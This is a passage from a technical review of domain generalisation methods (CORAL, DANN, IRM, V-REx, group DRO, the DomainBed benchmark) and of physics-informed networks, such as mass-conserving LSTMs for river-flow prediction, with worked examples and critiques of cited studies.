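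Most of these methods treat the network as two parts. A featuriser $\phi$ turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier $w$, often a single linear layer, turns the features into a prediction. $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$. When the domains are the same size, ordinary training minimises the sum of the $R^e$. The methods below add a penalty to that sum or change the weight of each domain in it.

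### Matching the features

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalises differences in the mean $\mu_e$ and covariance matrix $C_e$ of the features:

$$\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\lVert \mu_e-\mu_{e'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert_F^2\Big).$$

(The subscript $F$ means that one squares and adds all the entries of the matrix.) A developer can replace this by the squared MMD between the two sets of features. Adversarial training, or DANN, uses a second classifier that tries to identify the domain from the features. With $\theta$ for the weights of the main network and $\psi$ for those of the domain classifier, training solves

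$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}(\theta,\psi).$$

The domain classifier learns to lower its own loss $L_{\text{domain}}$, while the featuriser learns features that raise it.

All three methods are designed to shrink the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but doing so can make predictions less accurate. Suppose 30% of travellers take the train in one city and 60% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, any classifier built on them predicts "train" for the same share of travellers in each. Its error rates in the two cities must then add up to at least 30 percentage points, even if the original inputs perfectly determine every choice. C-DANN, a variant of adversarial training, avoids this problem by matching the features separately for train passengers and drivers.

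Matching can also fail when the outcome is equally common in every domain. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals, balanced so that tumours are equally common in each. To locate the source of the errors, they fitted a new linear classifier to the network's features using labels from the unseen hospital. If that classifier does badly, the features have lost information needed to detect tumours. This loss was the largest source of error for the better models, and the error from it became erratic once training had made the hospitals hard to tell apart. The researchers then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only a classifier on top by ERM. The hospitals remained easy to distinguish, yet the error at the test hospital was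 7.7%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. This shows that a model can do well at a new hospital without invariant features, but it does not isolate the effect of invariance, because the two networks also had different architectures.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) designed a test with a known right answer for their method, invariant risk minimisation. The task is to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads every digit correctly agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They also colour each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

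| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on the pooled training data, so using it lowers the loss that ordinary training (ERM) minimises. In the original experiment, ERM's accuracy was about 17% when the colours were reversed, compared with about 67% for invariant risk minimisation.

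Feature matching is poorly suited to this problem. Half the digits are red in both training domains, so a feature that records only the colour has the same distribution in each and incurs no penalty. The domains differ in how colour relates to the label. C-DANN could detect that difference, because among digits labelled "low" the share with the matching colour is 90% in one domain and 80% in the other.

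### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, compares the relation between features and labels directly. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot\circ\phi)\text{ for every } e.$$

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain each time the features change. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1. If the loss in some domain would fall when $w$ moved away from 1, the prediction is not optimal there. As Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write it, training minimises

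$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

In the coloured-digit example, with the label, shape and colour coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and squared error as the loss, the best prediction from colour alone on the pooled data is $0.7$ times the colour. In the first domain, where colour is more reliable, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $-0.14$, so increasing $w$ would reduce the loss. In the second domain the slope is $+0.14$, so decreasing $w$ would reduce it. The penalty is therefore $2\times0.14^2\approx0.039$. The best prediction from shape alone, $0.5$ times the shape, has a slope of zero in both domains and so has no penalty.

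But colour fits the training data much better. Its losses in the two domains add up to 1.02, compared with 1.50 for shape. Shape therefore has a lower penalised loss than the colour shortcut only when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.48/0.039$, or about 12.

### Equal losses and the worst domain

V-REx, or variance risk extrapolation, does without the gradient and penalises the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e R^e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e(R^e).$$

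Predicting from colour gives losses of 0.37 and 0.65, a variance of about 0.02, while predicting from shape gives 0.75 in both domains and a variance of zero. A large enough $\beta$ again favours shape. But some domains can be harder to predict than others. If travellers in one city choose more erratically than in another for reasons nobody recorded, even the best model has a higher loss there. Making worse predictions in the more predictable city then lowers the penalty.

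Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst domain,

$$\min_{\phi,w}\max_e R^e(w\circ\phi),$$

usually by raising the weight of a domain during training while its loss is high. This protects against a target that resembles the hardest training domain or a mixture of the training domains. It does not protect against the reversed digits. Even in the worse training domain, colour is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so group DRO has no reason to give up colour.

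Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, as Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A large network can memorise its training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every domain, so reweighting the domains has little effect. The network can still be wrong on most new examples from the hardest group. Stopping training early or penalising large weights prevents memorisation, so the training loss still differs between groups.

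### Shortcuts that satisfy the penalty

IRMv1 requires only that no rescaling of the classifier would do better, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring that no other classifier would. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this weaker condition can make the method fail on problems closely modelled on the coloured digits.

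Suppose the task is easier, with shape agreeing with the label in 90% of cases instead of 75%. The prediction $0.625\,s+0.331\,c$, where $s$ is the shape and $c$ the colour, then has zero slope with respect to $w$ in both training domains, so it has no penalty at any $\lambda$. Its average training loss is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best prediction from shape alone, so IRMv1 selects it. On the reversed colours its loss is 0.76, against 0.36 for shape. It still names the right class as often as shape does, because shape has the larger coefficient, but its confidence is badly wrong. The full version of IRM would rule out this prediction, because the colour can be worked out from its four possible values, and the best way to use the colour differs between the domains.

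Full IRM fails in a different way when there are too few training domains. Suppose the digits also carry a watermark. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second, while the watermark agrees 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. In both domains, both clues agree with the label in 72% of cases, only one does in 26%, and neither does in 2%. A network that counts how many clues point to each label is therefore using a feature that is invariant across the training domains, and this feature predicts the label better than shape does. The network fails if both clues reverse in the test domain. A third training domain in which both clues are 90% reliable would show that the feature is not invariant.

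In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved that, in their linear model, IRM reliably excludes the spurious features only if there are more training domains than spurious features. The railway company has five cities, so under this model IRM could reliably exclude at most four spurious features, and the cities surely differ in more respects than that. For non-linear features, the researchers constructed predictors that nearly satisfy the objective on the training domains but behave like ordinarily trained predictors on data sufficiently different from those domains.

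### How many domains and how many examples

Two theoretical papers from 2026 give formulas for the amount of data needed. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

$$N\ge\frac{A}{E}+B,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per domain, $E$ is the number of domains, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the network's flexibility and the accuracy wanted. With $A=10{,}000$ and $B=500$, five domains would need 2,500 examples each and fifty would need 700, but no number of domains would bring the requirement below 500.

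However, the derivation wrongly assumes that one classifier trained on all the domains fits them at least as well, on average, as separate classifiers trained on each. The separate classifiers always fit at least as well, and much better if the domains follow different rules. If two domains have opposite rules, a single classifier is wrong half the time, no matter how many examples it is trained on. The formula can therefore apply only to domains that share a rule. Zheng's bound for new domains also contains a term for their distance from the training domains, and extra training examples do not reduce that term.

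Zheng's companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), argues that a larger regularisation weight tightens the guarantee when there are few examples. But the guarantee limits only the difference between training and target loss. A penalty strong enough to make the network predict a constant could keep that difference small and leave both losses high.

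*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the rule to differ between domains, as long as similar domains have similar rules. The method trains one classifier per domain and combines those from the domains whose inputs most resemble the target's, so it requires unlabelled target inputs when the model is used. One part of the error bound is proportional to $(K/E)^{1/d}$, where $K$ is the number of classifiers combined, $E$ is the number of training domains, and $d$ is the number of dimensions along which domains vary. Halving that part with $K$ fixed takes $2^d$ times as many domains, which is four times as many if cities differ in two respects and 1,024 times as many if they differ in ten. This is an upper bound, so fewer domains may be enough in practice, but five cities would cover very little of a ten-dimensional range.

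Adding training domains can even lower accuracy if the penalty covers all of them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a feature may be reliable in some domains but not in others, and that each added domain makes the penalty more likely to remove it. They tested this on rotated and coloured digits by dividing a fixed number of training examples among more and more domains. Accuracy with CORAL first rose and then fell.

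| Weight of the CORAL penalty | Best accuracy | Accuracy with the most domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| 250 | 68.8% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Having fewer examples in each domain may explain some of the fall. But the number of examples per domain was the same in every row, and the fall grows from 2.6 to 7.9 points as the penalty gets stronger.

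### DomainBed and the choice of the penalty weight

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite to compare them. For its first version they ran nine algorithms, including ERM, on the seven datasets, trying 20 random settings for each combination of algorithm and held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

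Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first is to pick the network most accurate on held-out examples from the training domains. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn, average the accuracy on the domains left out, and retrain on all the training domains with the best setting. The third is to pick the network that does best on examples from the target domain. They call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, since the developer is supposed to have no target data. The table gives average accuracy for the methods described above, except V-REx, which was not among the nine tested.

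| Method | All datasets: training domains | All datasets: one domain left out | All datasets: oracle | Coloured digits: training domains | Coloured digits: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
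| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the rules. The ERM networks also beat the best previously published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this improvement mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning.

The coloured-digits columns average over all the held-out domains, not just the one with reversed colours, but they show how much the selection rule matters. IRM is 11.7 points ahead of ERM with the oracle, but 0.2 points behind with validation data from the training domains. The earlier accuracies explain why. On new digits with the training colours, a network that follows shape scores 75% and one that follows colour scores 85%, so selecting on such data picks a setting at which the penalty has failed to remove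 the shortcut. Leaving out one domain does not help when there are only two training domains, because each network then trains on a single domain, which leaves nothing for an invariance penalty to compare.

The weight $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the method has any effect, and in-domain validation tends to select small values whenever the shortcut is useful in-domain. A developer who expects the colours to reverse could choose a large $\lambda$ for that reason, but the training data do not contain this information about the target domain. Even with oracle selection, IRM's average on the six datasets other than the coloured digits was about 1.8 points below ERM's.

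Later studies gave similar results. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight algorithms on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. On the X-rays, none was consistently better than ERM. On the intensive-care records, some were slightly better when the researchers added a false clue, but only if it was strong. The paper also cites WILDS benchmark results in which IRM and CORAL scored more than ten points below ERM on Camelyon17.

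Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, quote a 2025 paper in which a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. They suggest this is because a single classifier works well in every domain of the usual image benchmarks, so pooling the data is enough. The weak shortcuts in many benchmarks, discussed earlier, may be another reason. When the best classifier differs between domains, pooling is provably worse than using information about the domain. Suppose 80% of travellers with certain fares and travel times take the train in one kind of city, and 30% in another equally common kind. A model without information about the city predicts "train" for all of them and is wrong 45% of the time, while one given the kind of city is wrong 25% of the time. An invariance penalty cannot close this gap, because it too produces a single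 classifier for all cities.

### Moderate and strong penalties

A moderate penalty can help where a stronger one ruins the features. Galstyan and colleagues tested another version of the coloured digits, in which every domain had its own random colour for each digit. Most methods got more than 80% of the digits wrong in new domains. Penalising the information that features contained about the domain, with a weight close to 1, reduced the test error to 9%, the same as in training. At higher weights the features collapsed, and the error rose even on the training domains.

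Nguyen and colleagues try to avoid such harm by matching fewer domains. Their method trains several sub-networks, or experts, and matches features only between domains that share an expert. On the PACS pictures, a network with experts but no matching scored 89.1%, and matching across all domains lowered this to 87.1%. Selective matching alone scored 89.0%, so it avoided the harm but did not improve on no matching. The full method, which adds terms that control how inputs reach the experts, scored 90.9%.

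Performance does not always collapse as the penalty weight increases. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) varied the weight of a penalty on differences between domains, using jet engine data. The error fell by 3.88 units as the weight rose from 0 to 1 and increased by only 1.4 at higher weights, so every weight tested was better than no penalty. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, raising the weight from 0.5 to 5 changed accuracy by at most about five points, mostly upwards. That is only a tenfold range, and a much stronger penalty might still have done harm. Weights cannot be compared between methods because each penalty has its own scale.

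A theory by Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explains why a useful range can exist and where it ends. In their simplest model, the network uses a feature through the product of two weights. Let $a$ be the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $\gamma$ the amount by which the feature varies between domains, and $\mu$ the strength of weight decay. One type of penalty removes the feature completely once its weight reaches

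$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$, a shortcut with $a=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$ disappears at $\lambda=4.8$, while a stable feature with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$ disappears at $\lambda=120$. Any $\lambda$ between these values removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. The stable feature's $\gamma$ is not exactly zero because small samples from two domains differ by chance. If that noise raises $\gamma$ to 0.2, the upper limit on $\lambda$ drops from 120 to 12. In the researchers' experiments, networks lost stable features at weaker penalties with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192.

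The theory also predicts differences between the methods, and these appeared in tests of small networks on artificial data. CORAL and MMD removed the shortcut at a finite penalty weight, while V-REx shrank it gradually. IRM's performance could improve and then drop sharply, group DRO left part of the shortcut in place, and adversarial training varied widely between random seeds. A developer who tries only a few values of $\lambda$ could easily miss the range where IRM helps.

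### Where the penalties helped

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained the clearest recent successes. They planted shortcuts in three collections of texts (book reviews, news articles and film plots) in three ways. The first was to insert a word that agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training domain, 90% in the other and none at test. The second linked the shortcut to the label through a hidden common cause, and the third through a biased selection of examples. When the shortcut was reversed at test, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM in-domain. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the useful features were already available and IRM only had to select among them.

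These conditions favour IRM because the shortcut's strength differs clearly between the training domains, the true relation stays the same, and the shortcut reverses completely at test. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text, and more when the experimenters built the domains to differ in a known bias. Dividing the data by hospital or city helps IRM only if the shortcut's strength happens to differ between those domains.

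Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, report gains with real hospitals. They used records from four hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours, training on three systems and testing on the fourth. Their network combines adversarial training with a penalty on differences between the best linear classifiers $w_e$ for each hospital:

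$$\sum_{e,e'}\lVert w_e-w_{e'}\rVert^2.$$

| Measure | Ordinary training | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC, new hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Calibration error, new hospital | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy in identifying the hospital from the features | 72.1% | 39.7% |

With only one of the penalties, the AUROC at the new hospital was 0.831 or 0.834, depending on which was used, so each seems to contribute. The gain of 0.023 would matter in practice because it recovers half of the drop in AUROC that ordinary training shows at the new hospital. But it comes from a single held-out hospital system and has no error bars, and models transfer much better to some hospitals than to others. The methods and results sections also give no rule for choosing the two penalty weights, and on DomainBed the way such settings were chosen was enough to create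 or remove an advantage of more than ten points. The study is a good reason to test such penalties at more hospitals, but weaker evidence that they would help at any particular one.

Its assumption is plausible for some clinical tasks. Zhang and Li assume that a hospital's practices affect which measurements are recorded but not how a patient's condition leads to the outcome. That could hold for deterioration over two days. It is less likely to hold for readmission within 30 days, which depends on when a hospital discharges patients and what care is available afterwards. For readmission, the relation between condition and outcome differs between hospitals, as in Zhu and colleagues' example.

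All these studies measured accuracy, AUROC or calibration, and none checked whether predictions move in the right direction when an input changes. For the railway, an invariance penalty would probably not correct a wrong direction. Suppose a fare increase of one euro really lowers the train's share by 1 percentage point, but the recorded share rises by 2 points per euro in one city and 0.5 in another because of rush-hour pricing, as in the earlier example. No single slope fits both cities, so a strong IRM penalty pushes the network to ignore the fare. The predicted share then stays the same whatever the fare, and the true effect of $-1$ remains unknown. If rush-hour pricing were the same in every city, the slope would be the same too, and the penalty would leave the wrong sign in place.

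## Building physical laws and symmetries into the network

Invariance penalties are meant to find stable relations by comparing training domains. In the physical sciences, people often know some of these relations already. For example, water is conserved as it moves from clouds to rivers, and rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. A developer can use such knowledge to rescale the inputs, make the network obey a conservation law, or build a symmetry into its layers.

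### Supplying the right non-linearity

Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, generated 100 points on the curve $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1 and fitted a ReLU network with one layer of eight units. Its mean squared error on the training points was about 0.00005, but between 1 and 2 it continued in a nearly straight line and fell further and further below the curve, as expected from the linear extrapolation theorem. Pastore and Carnini then trained the same kind of network on two inputs, $x$ and $x^2$. This network fitted the curve equally well up to 1 and much better beyond it.

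Adding $x^2$ as a second input gives the network no new information, since it can be computed from $x$. But it makes the target a linear function of the inputs, which a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly. The network may not learn this linear function, although it is the easiest way to fit the data. Pastore and Carnini also knew the right formula in advance, and they warn that irrelevant extra inputs can make predictions worse.

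Error bars are a poor substitute for the formula. Pastore and Carnini trained 100 networks on different random subsets of the points, with $x$ as the only input, and used the range containing 68% of the predictions as the error bar. The true curve stayed within this range only up to about $x=1.25$.

Xu and colleagues found the same effect in graph networks, which process data made of points and links, such as stations and the railway lines between them. Suppose the task is to find the shortest travel time from a fixed starting station to every other station. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

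$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest time to station $u$ using at most $k$ links, $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $w(v,u)$ is the time from $v$ to $u$. If one neighbour is 30 minutes from the start and 10 from $u$, and another is 20 from the start and 15 from $u$, the answer is the smaller of 40 and 35.

A graph network has a similar structure. At each step, a small network computes a message from every neighbour, and the station combines the messages, usually by adding them. The small network then has to approximate the minimum, which is non-linear. If the designer takes the minimum of the messages instead, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers. Xu and colleagues found that this version did much better on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and travel times. The change mattered less within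 the training distribution, so in-domain scores would have given a developer little reason to make it.

They also predicted the motion of bodies under gravity. They left the network unchanged and gave it, for each pair of bodies, the expression from Newton's law that combines mass and distance. This reduced the error for masses and distances outside the training range. But extrapolation still depended on the training data. In the shortest-path task, networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs extrapolated worse than those trained on graphs of intermediate density.

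### Inputs that change less between domains

Rescaling an input can also bring new cases inside the training range. Tom Beucler and colleagues used this approach in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024). Climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so researchers train networks to predict the combined effect of clouds on each grid cell from its temperature and humidity. These networks often fail when the simulated climate is warmer than the one in training.

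One reason is that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. In a climate 8 °C warmer, the amount of vapour can therefore be about 70% higher, well outside the training range. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. It is also more directly related to cloud formation, because clouds form when air approaches saturation. Beucler and colleagues replaced absolute humidity with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of how strongly a parcel of air would rise. With these inputs, networks trained on a cold climate stayed accurate in a much warmer one, and the approach worked in three atmospheric models. These were offline tests, in which the network's errors could not feed back into the simulated weather.

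The railway company could similarly replace the fare with the price per kilometre. If its recorded trips cost about €0.20 per kilometre, an €80 ticket for 400 kilometres would match them on this measure, even though the company has no record of fares that high. But travellers may care about the total, because €80 is a large expense whatever the distance. If so, people facing the same price per kilometre would choose differently on long routes, and the company would have replaced a covariate shift with a concept shift. Rescaling works for clouds because physicists have good reasons to expect relative humidity to have much the same effect in both climates.

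### A network that conserves water

River-flow prediction is a good way to test whether building conservation laws into a network helps, because researchers have long records from hundreds of rivers. The standard network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads about a year of daily weather and updates a set of internal memory values each day. It does not require the water leaving a catchment (the area that drains into a river) to match the water that entered.

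The mass-conserving LSTM treats its memory values as stores of water, measured in millimetres over the catchment. If $c_{t-1}$ is the list of stores on the previous day and $x_t$ is today's rain and snow, then

$$m_t=R_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,x_t,\qquad c_t=(1-o_t)\odot m_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot m_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The fractions $i_t$ add up to 1 and divide the new water among the stores. Each column of the matrix $R_t$ also adds up to 1, so moving water between stores neither creates nor destroys any. The fractions $o_t$ determine how much leaves each store. If the stores hold 80 mm and 20 mm of rain falls, the water kept and the water released always add up to 100 mm, whatever weights the network has learned.

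Some water evaporates or seeps away without reaching the river. One store therefore serves as a "trash cell", and the network doesn't count water released from it in the predicted flow. The constraint keeps the predicted flow from exceeding the water the catchment has received, but the prediction can still be much lower, because the network may send any amount to the trash cell.

The ordinary LSTM has a different weakness in floods. Its final memory outputs $h_d$ always lie between −1 and 1, and the predicted flow is $\max(0,\,b+\sum_d w_d h_d)$. The prediction therefore can't exceed $b+\sum_d|w_d|$ (when that is positive), however hard it rains. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments and gave it artificial extreme rainfall. The LSTM's ceiling was well below the most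 extreme flows in its training data. The mass-conserving version has no such ceiling, because it releases a fraction of the water it holds.

### Floods rarer than any in training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, compared the two networks on 498 catchments in the United States. They trained the networks on years without a flood larger than a five-year flood, which is the peak flow that a river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any given year. They then tested the networks on years with a larger flood. They also calibrated the Sacramento model, which describes a catchment as a few connected water stores, on the same training years. The comparison included the US National Water Model too, which its developers had calibrated on different years, without excluding extreme floods.

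The main score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\mathrm{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(\hat y_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t(y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the measured flow, $\hat y_t$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table gives medians over the catchments. For the ordinary years, the researchers trained the networks on a normal run of years.

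| Model | NSE, ordinary years | NSE, flood years | Error in highest 2% of flows, ordinary years | Error in highest 2% of flows, flood years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is higher in flood years because flow varies more, which increases the denominator. Both networks beat the two traditional models on NSE, even in flood years. The mass constraint made little difference to the score in ordinary years and lowered it in flood years. All the models underestimated the highest flows, the constrained network more than the ordinary LSTM. This last measure is unstable, though, and in an older test period the constrained network had the slightly smaller error.

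The flood-year results need some caution. *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the code separating training and test data started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October. After the correction, both networks still beat the Sacramento model on every measure, but all three got worse at similar rates as floods became rarer. The National Water Model did best on floods expected less than once in 25 years, though the comparison favours it because of its calibration data. The correction gives no new medians, so the flood-year columns are approximate and are better evidence that the constraint failed to help than that it did harm.

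The test also requires less extrapolation than it may seem. Of the 1,620 flood years, 1,260 had floods with return periods between 5 and 25 years. And since each network learned from all the catchments together, a flow that was extreme for one river may have been ordinary for another.

Frame and colleagues had expected the constraint to help, because an ordinary LSTM can "forget" the water from an unusually heavy storm. They point out that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. The trash cell also limits what the constraint can do, because a network can underestimate a flood by counting too much of the water as lost and still conserve mass.

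Measurement errors are another possible reason. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls, the gauges record 70 mm, and 80 mm flows down the river. A network that conserves the recorded water has to take at least 10 mm from its stores, while an ordinary LSTM can learn to predict more flow from such storms than the recorded rain could supply. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints*, by some of the same researchers, tested this explanation, and its abstract reports that enforcing the balance appears to reduce overall accuracy.

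Building more hydrology into the model may help with the largest floods. Hybrid models combine a neural network with a traditional hydrological model that explicitly tracks stores and flows of water. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza and Loritz (2025) found that hybrid models performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases, but had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks in the most extreme cases.

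### Rivers in a warmer climate

Mass conservation might still improve a model's response to warming. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) tested this on 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes, with 141 for training and 71 for testing. It then raised every temperature by 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. Warmer air evaporates more water, so average river flow should fall.

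The expected drop in flow depends on potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount of water that soil and plants would lose to the air if they had plenty of it. One common formula calculates PET from temperature and day length, and another from the energy available at the surface. The two give similar values in today's climate, but after 4 °C of warming the temperature formula gives much higher values, which hydrologists consider unrealistic. A sensible model should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow when it is given the energy-based values.

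Three traditional models predicted median declines in flow of 17% to 25% with the temperature formula and only 6% to 9% with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a decline of about 20% even with the energy formula, although it had been much better than the traditional models at predicting past flows in watersheds outside its training set. The mass-conserving LSTM also responded little to the choice of formula.

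Conserving mass does not determine how river flow responds to warming, because the law constrains only the total amount of water and not how it divides between evaporation and flow. Over many years, changes in storage are small, so river flow is roughly precipitation minus evaporation and other losses. Suppose 1,000 mm of precipitation falls each year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. A network could predict that warming raises evaporation by 30 mm, which reduces the flow by 7.5%, or by 80 mm, which reduces it by 20%, and it would conserve water exactly in either case.

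The training data bias networks toward the larger estimate. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of American watersheds with nearly equal precipitation. On average, a watershed 4 °C warmer than its pair had about 20% less flow and 20% more PET, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. The warming alone would raise PET by only about 11.5%. Because temperature and sunlight are correlated in the data, a network can attribute the effect of both to temperature. An LSTM trained on 531 watersheds across the country, including much warmer ones, still predicted a median flow decline of 25% for watersheds in the Great Lakes basin.

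Training on more data had worked better for correcting the direction of the response. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, an LSTM trained on 15 Californian watersheds predicted that warming would increase annual flow in six of them. The national LSTM predicted an increase in only about 5% of its watersheds, and some of those contain glaciers, whose meltwater could really increase the flow for a time.

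To correct the size of the response, Wi and Steinschneider added a second constraint. If the network sends more water to the trash cell than PET allows, the excess returns to the river:

$$y_t=\sum_{d=1}^{D-1}h_{t,d}+\max(0,\,h_{t,D}-\mathrm{PET}_t),$$

where $h_{t,D}$ is the output of the trash cell. If the network assigns 6 mm to losses on a day when PET is 4 mm, the other 2 mm count as river flow. With this cap, the network's declines closely followed those of the traditional models for both formulas. It also estimated evaporation about as well as the best of them, though it had trained only on river flow. Its flow predictions for unfamiliar watersheds remained competitive with those of the other networks.

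The cap sets a maximum for water losses but no minimum. Wi and Steinschneider also adjusted each watershed's long-term climate averages, which the networks use as inputs, to match the warming. All three networks then predicted more flow in 15% to 40% of watersheds, depending on the network and the formula. The cap also did little to improve the timing of snowmelt, which shifted less than in the traditional models. And the cap is valid only if evaporation is the only water loss, which is not the case where cities pump water out or it drains underground into another basin.

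There are no measurements from the warmer climate, so the comparison shows agreement with established theory, not accuracy. The scenario also changes temperature without changing humidity or sunlight, which may never happen in reality. But it tests whether a network has separated the effects of these inputs.

Penalties in the loss can also target such responses. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Short-Term Flood Prediction* (2026) describes an LSTM trained with penalties for breaking hydrological rules. In simulated extreme conditions, its predictions kept moving in the expected direction, while those of an ordinary LSTM were erratic. As in the warming test, there are no measured flows to check the predictions against.

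In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a general set of 37 such checks. For example, warmer air with the same rain must reduce runoff, and an extra storm must not change the flow on earlier days. In a preliminary experiment, a model with a hidden 15% water loss still had an NSE of 0.93, against 0.97 for one that conserved water. They then evaluated 32 models, including three built to be physically exact. Process-based models passed 76% of the checks that applied to them, and AI models passed 74%. These averages cannot show which group is better, because the models provide different outputs and so were not all given the same checks, and 49% of the possible results are missing. The failures came from responses to changed conditions and from stores outside their physical limits, not from the long-term water balance, so a conservation law on its own would probably not have prevented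 most of them.

### Weather beyond the training record

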